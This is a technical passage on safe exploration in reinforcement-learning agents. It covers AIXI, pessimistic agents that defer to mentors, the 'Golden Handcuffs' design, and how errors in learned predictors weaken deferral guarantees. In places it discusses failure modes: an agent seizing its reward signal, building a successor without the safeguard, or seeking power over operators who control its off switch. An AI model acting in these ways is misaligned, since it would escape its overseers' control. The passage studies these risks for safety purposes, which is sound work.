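This probability is one in a thousand after 1,000 steps and one in a million after a million steps, and it goes to zero. The agent still dies with probability 1, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, and when the probabilities of independent events have an infinite sum, at least one of the events almost surely occurs.

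If the probability is instead 1/t², the chance of surviving to the end of step T is (T + 1)/(2T), which approaches 1/2, so half of all such agents live forever.

Early caution helps only one of the two agents. If both avoid the action until step 1,001, the agent that takes it with probability 1/t has an even chance of dying by step 2,000 and still dies eventually with probability 1. The agent that takes it with probability 1/t² survives forever with probability 1000/1001.

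The agent that tries the action with probability 1/t² can survive, but it tries the action only finitely often even if the action is harmless. If the action begins to give reward 1 after the last try, the agent will never find out. No other schedule of independent tries avoids this dilemma. If the probabilities have an infinite sum, the agent eventually takes the fatal action, and if the sum is finite, it eventually stops trying.

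AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks better in this light. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a left button that always pays 0.5 and a right button that pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the right button never paying and 1/4 to its paying from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the right button at once is worth about 0.59, so AIXI explores. But if a try at step 100 brings nothing, the chance that the button will ever begin to pay falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most

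102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.46

which is less than 0.5. From then on AIXI always presses left, and it may miss a reward that begins later. Cohen and colleagues call such behavior reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop. It is reasonable only as far as the prior is, however, since the same calculation under a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from ever trying a harmless button.

### Can anyone set a minimum rate?

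The forum commenters who disagreed about forced exploration were thinking of a training phase. A permanent minimum rate of exploration would extend the proposal to the agent's whole lifetime. The dispute would then depend on whether designers can choose that rate without a good prior.

Random exploration can remedy a bad prior if only learning matters. AIQI shows that a small fixed exploration rate is enough in the long run, given a grain of truth. But no rate is adequate if the agent must also survive. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which one is fatal and another is far better than the rest, and it explores by choosing among all 100 at random. At any exploration rate, it is as likely to try the fatal action first as the best one. A rate low enough to keep its lifetime risk of death at 1 percent also leaves it with only about a 1 percent chance of ever finding the best action.

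To improve on these odds, the agent has to explore some actions more readily than others, which requires someone to know which actions are likely to be fatal. The commenter who called forced exploration inadequate with a bad prior is therefore right about safety. But this knowledge can come from outside the agent's prior, either from an operator who chooses which actions to force or, as Cohen and colleagues propose, from a trusted mentor who explores on the agent's behalf.

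### Where exploration does little harm

Asymptotic optimality does not account for what an agent has already lost, so it is not evidence that the agent is safe. In an environment where mistakes can do lasting harm, it is evidence that the agent is unsafe. This danger disappears in environments where the effects of mistakes do not last.

In episodic tasks, such as games or simulations, the environment resets after each attempt while the agent keeps what it has learned. If an agent makes a fatal move with probability 1/n in the nth episode, it can expect to lose about 14 of a million episodes. An agent with only one life that takes the same risk at the nth step has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a million steps.

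In recoverable environments, where the agent can make up for its mistakes without a restart, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy approaches zero over time.

Cohen and colleagues think the common assumption that every mistake is reversible is more dangerous than most simplifications. Wrongly assuming that noise follows a bell curve often makes an algorithm fail only slightly, but wrongly assuming that it can recover from anything may make it fail catastrophically. The agent cannot safely test this assumption, because it would have to make a mistake to find out whether that mistake can be undone.

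## Pessimistic priors as a safety device

An agent that does not know which mistakes are permanent can still treat any unfamiliar action as a possible cause of permanent loss. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI treat every departure from one policy this way, which Leike and Hutter presented as a defect. Since 2020, researchers have deliberately designed agents that expect permanent loss in unfamiliar situations and call on a trusted mentor when they need to enter one.

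### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) starts from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome of a complex environment in advance. The paper's agent updates its weights on environments by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. It then takes the highest-weighted environments until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total, rather than averaging over all of them. It chooses the policy whose worst-case value across this set is highest.

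Suppose a delivery robot can take a familiar route or a new one, and has three candidate environments:

| Environment | Weight | Value of familiar route | Value of new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |

The new route has an average value of about 0.86, so AIXI would take it. An agent with β = 0.95 considers only A and B, which hold 0.96 of the weight. The new route is worth at least 0.8 in both, so this agent takes it too. With β = 0.97, the agent must also consider C, where the new route is worth nothing, so it stays on the familiar route.

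Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent randomly draws one environment and one model of the mentor, according to its current weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve there. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the two values are 0.8 and 0.6 and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers to the mentor one time in ten. It always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

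Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's classes of environments and mentors contain the true ones, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive number. This agent has to do only as well as its mentor, whereas the asymptotically optimal agents try every accessible action and so eventually destroy themselves.

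### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem applies to any event E that a program can recognize quickly enough from the history, such as a robot opening a chemical store. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause E. The proof uses a copy μ_E of the true environment μ that behaves identically until E happens and gives reward 0 forever afterward.

1. The agent's class contains μ_E, because a program can run μ and check for E at each step.
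2. Until E happens, both environments give every percept the same probability, so the weight of μ_E remains a fixed fraction c_E of the weight of μ.
3. The weight of the true environment rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its initial value, for example, is at most 1 in 100.
4. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays among the environments the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

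The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Suppose μ starts with a weight of 2^(−20) and c_E is 2^(−10). To keep the risk below 1 percent, the agent can ignore at most about one part in 10^11 of its total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of μ. If that weight reached 1/2, the agent could ignore up to about five parts in a million.

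Designers do not have to describe E, or even recognize it when it happens. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the guarantee covers only the action that completes an event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. Whatever β is, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99 percent certain that the choices are biased. By the theorem, a very pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that brings the observer to 99 percent. The mentor therefore probably makes it, when a toss happens to land heads after the agent has supplied most of the evidence.

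Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could deter an agent from seizing its reward signal. If the agent cannot rule out that its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction, the worst-case value of seizing the signal is low. They do not consider the matter settled. Their agent is also intractable for all but very simple classes of environments.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen replaced the worst case with an ordinary average and a very large possible loss. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments that give rewards as low as −L. The optimizer, the part of the agent that maximizes expected reward under this prior, acts most of the time. A mentor takes over whenever the best expected value falls to −1 or below:

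V_ξ^*(h) ≤ −1

If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). For L = 2^30, or about a billion, that probability is about one in 540 million.

A dogmatic prior keeps an agent on one chosen policy by raising the weight of a hell. The Golden Handcuffs agent leaves hells at the tiny weights that any universal prior gives them and increases the loss instead. A large loss L makes the agent avoid every new event that is simple enough to describe.

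### Novelty as a stopping point

To say which situations count as new, Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and has to halt at a particular point without looking at what comes next. The stopping complexity of the history up to that point is the length of the shortest program that does this:

K_stop(x) = min { length(p) : p halts after reading exactly x }

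Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare the task to telling a driver where to leave a long road. "Take the Nth exit" requires about log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth exit. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" has the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver has to decide before seeing the bridge.

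Vovk and Pavlovic introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016) and called it time complexity. They modeled a law of nature as a program that lists the observations the law prohibits. The moment when an observation first refutes a simple law has low complexity.

The first time an agent presses a red button is also such a moment, since "stop at the first press of the red button" is a short program. For the nth occurrence of an event E, the program also has to specify n:

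K_stop(x) ≤ K(E) + K(n) + a constant

Here K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E. Specifying that a press is number 9,377 can take up to about 20 bits, so a familiar event usually has a higher stopping complexity than a new one.

Moments of low complexity are rare. Each program halts at most once along a given history, and there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits. Even an infinite life therefore contains fewer than 1,024 moments with a complexity below 10 bits. Some of these moments are uneventful, because a step number such as 2^40 is easy to describe even if nothing unusual happens at that step.

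### Why the optimizer never goes first

The safety theorem says that there is a constant C such that, if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the optimizer never causes E before a mentor has done so. The proof finds a lower bound on the weight of environments that punish E.

1. Take any program p′ for an environment that fits the history so far, and a program q that halts when E first happens.
2. Combine them into an environment that returns the percepts of p′ until q halts and gives reward −L forever afterward. The combined program is longer than p′ by the length of q plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions that join them.
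3. Do this for every p′. After an action that causes E for the first time, the resulting environments together have a probability of at least about 2^(−K(E)), up to a constant factor.
4. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the expected loss from these environments pulls the value of that action down to −1 or below.
5. The optimizer acts only if its best action has a value above −1, so it never chooses an action that causes E for the first time.

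The full proof adds up the contributions of all programs that halt at the same point, not only the shortest. It also covers repetitions. The optimizer can cause the nth occurrence of E only if

n (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

Suppose K(E) + C is 30 and L is 2^40, about a thousand times the required minimum. The optimizer then cannot cause E until E has happened at least 37 times. A larger L raises the number of times E must happen first.

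The program that recognizes E must give an answer for every history, but there is no limit on how long it can run. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, designers do not need to write this program, only to choose an L large enough for the most complex event they want to prevent.

### Catching up with the best mentor

If the agent handed over control only when the value fell to −1, it would not learn everything its mentors know. It therefore also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for a period that grows with the logarithm of t. If there are several mentors, it chooses one at random each time.

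Ebtekar and Cohen measured the agent's regret by how often its value falls noticeably below that of its best mentor. For every ε > 0, the expected number of steps among the first T at which the shortfall is at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the expected share of such steps goes to zero. The bound applies to mentors that the agent selects with a probability of at least ε/log T, a threshold that any mentor with a fixed positive chance of selection meets once T is large enough.

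A bad prior weakens this guarantee only slightly. The proof depends on the prior through ln(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true environment. A dogmatic prior with ε = 1/1024 reduces w by a factor of about 1,000, which adds about 7 to ln(1/w). The mentors also keep demonstrating their policies forever, though less and less often, so even a dogma that takes effect only after step one million cannot outlast the demonstrations. But the agent is only guaranteed to do as well as the best mentor, and if all mentors avoid a harmless button, it may never learn what the button does.

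### The price of a large L

The handovers for safety are finite in number. Whenever the agent expects a loss that does not come, the environments that predicted it lose weight, and the true environment gains. The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or below is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) · ln(1/w)

Take K(E) + C = 30, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a prior weight of 2^(−100) for the true environment. The smallest sufficient L is 2^30, and the bound is

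(1.07 × 10^9 / 0.01) × 69.3 ≈ 7 × 10^12

At a thousand steps per second, the upper bound on how long a mentor could be in charge is more than 230 years. The actual time may be much shorter, but each additional bit in K(E) doubles both the required L and the bound.

The explicit bound behind the regret result is weaker still. It limits the sum of squared shortfalls over T steps, but that sum cannot exceed T anyway, because values lie between 0 and 1. With a single mentor and the same numbers, the bound contains a term of about 3 × 10^20 × T^(2/3). That term falls below T only after more than 10^61 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing over any realistic lifetime.

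Both K(E) and C depend on the reference machine, so the prior still matters. The L needed for the same protection grows exponentially with the number of bits the machine needs to describe E, as does the number of steps for which a mentor may have to act. Ten more bits make both about a thousand times larger, and with a thousand more bits, no practical L would be enough. The invariance theorem limits the difference between any two machines, so designers could in principle make L large enough for both.

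### What the handcuffs block and what they miss

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad. If E is an achievement beyond the mentors' abilities, a large L prevents the agent from reaching it for the same reason it prevents a catastrophe. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that they are safe. Each mentor also acts in a situation that the optimizer and other mentors have shaped, so a mentor that is safe when acting alone might still complete a harmful event.

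Like AIXI, the agent is not computable. Cohen and Hutter's approach of considering only events that a program can recognize within a time limit would make the agent computable but still very slow.

The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard. A mentor that takes over the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule out the agent being the first to launch such a successor only if a sufficiently short program could recognize the launch from the history.

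An older idea for controlling an agent is to make it plan as if its off switch did nothing, so that it has no reason to guard the switch. Ebtekar and Cohen observe that such an agent may still learn that its operators expect the switch to work and will scrap the agent if the switch fails, which gives it a reason to seek power over them. Their optimizer similarly plans as if no mentor would take over. They expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own expectations trigger the handover, and a mentor can then redirect the agent or shut it down.

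### Small average errors in rare environments

A practical version of either agent would replace the mixture ξ with a learned predictor ρ, such as a neural network. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examine how this replacement affects prediction in a setting without actions. They assume that ρ predicts sequences drawn from ξ almost as well as ξ does, with an expected loss at most η bits higher over a whole sequence. They measure error as the sum over all steps of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.

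Averaged over environments with the prior as weights, the predictor's extra error is at most 0.69 × η. In a single environment μ, however, it can be of the order of

η × 2^(K(μ))

For example, suppose an environment produces one fixed sequence whose beginning has a probability of only 2^(−30) in ξ. Let ρ agree with ξ everywhere except after this beginning, where it treats the next million bits as fair coin tosses. This adds at most a million bits of loss, one per step, in about one training sequence out of a billion, so η is about 0.001. In the environment itself, ρ makes a million useless predictions and accumulates a squared error of about 500,000. If the environment's weight is also close to 2^(−30), the error of ξ there would be about 20.

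Li and Teng proved that infinitely many computable environments allow an error of this order. They also calculated the effect of changing the reference machine. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, a predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested with the other's has an average extra error of the order of

c + 4^c × η

For the exact mixture, η is 0 and only the harmless c remains. For a learned predictor, a ten-bit difference can multiply η by about a million in this bound. So prediction's tolerance for bad machines, which action lacks, depends partly on having the exact mixture.

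### How actions multiply the error

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, October 2026) extended the analysis to agents. An agent's training data come from some policy, and the agent may later act differently. Each history and next action has one probability of being reached under the new policy and another under the training policy, both calculated in ξ. The coverage coefficient κ is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. If the training policy follows a certain course of action in one episode out of a hundred and the new policy always follows it, κ is 100.

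For infinitely many computable environments μ, the extra prediction error can then be of the order of

κ η 2^(K(μ))

Here η is the number of bits by which the learned predictor's expected loss on a training episode exceeds ξ's. The factor 2^(K(μ)) reflects how rare the true environment is under the prior.

With κ = 100, η = 0.001 and K(μ) = 30, the product is about 10^8, although an error this large can build up only over a very long episode. Suwandi showed that computable predictors can also make errors this large, but set no limit on the predictors' size or running time, so the result does not show that trained networks make such errors.

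The two kinds of rarity multiply only if the agent has already seen evidence for μ when it makes the poorly covered prediction. While all environments look the same, the prediction does not depend on which one is true, so the factor 2^(K(μ)) disappears. In the worst case, the history first reveals a rare environment, and the agent then acts in a way that was rare in training.

Training more on rare environments does not correct poor coverage of actions. If trainers let a policy control one episode in a hundred, κ for that policy is at most 100. But collecting this data for a dangerous policy means taking the dangerous actions. Simulation would avoid this, but it helps only if it matches the real environment.

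### Handing over at the right moment

A mentor can protect the agent only if the agent defers when it should. Suwandi derived how accurate a learned predictor has to be for this, in a simplified setting with episodes of fixed length. Let b be a bound on how much the learned and the ideal model can differ in the probability they give to any event, under any policy the agent considers. Let ζ be the error from imperfect planning. Returns range from −L to 1, so the learned and the ideal agent are certain to make the same decision about deferring if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than

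(L + 1) b + ζ

For L = 2^30 and perfect planning, this margin stays below 1 only if b is below about 10^(−9). Even if training covers every course of action as often as the agent will use it, Suwandi's bound guarantees such a small b only when η is below about 2.5 × 10^(−18) bits. Because the safety theorem requires a large L, the decision to defer is very sensitive to errors in the predictor.

Designers can raise the threshold by (L + 1)b so that the agent defers to the mentor whenever the ideal agent would. But expected values never exceed 1, so if the original threshold is −1 and (L + 1)b is at least 2, the agent always defers.

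The error may also be largest when deferring matters most. After a history with probability p in training, the expected extra loss on the rest of the episode can be as high as η/p. If only one training episode in a million contains a certain emergency, the predictor's expected extra loss after that emergency can be a million times its average. New situations, in which the ideal agent would call a mentor, are likely to be similarly rare in training.

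An agent can decide correctly when to defer and still act unsafely. In one of Suwandi's examples, two environments are equally probable. The first gives a reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the second does the reverse. Both actions have an expected value of 1/2, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing action 0. An arbitrarily small error in a learned predictor can make action 1 look slightly better. With a threshold of 0, neither agent defers, but in the first environment the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails. Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem is unaffected because it assumes the exact mixture. An approximate version of their agent would need a separate guarantee for the optimizer's actions between handovers.
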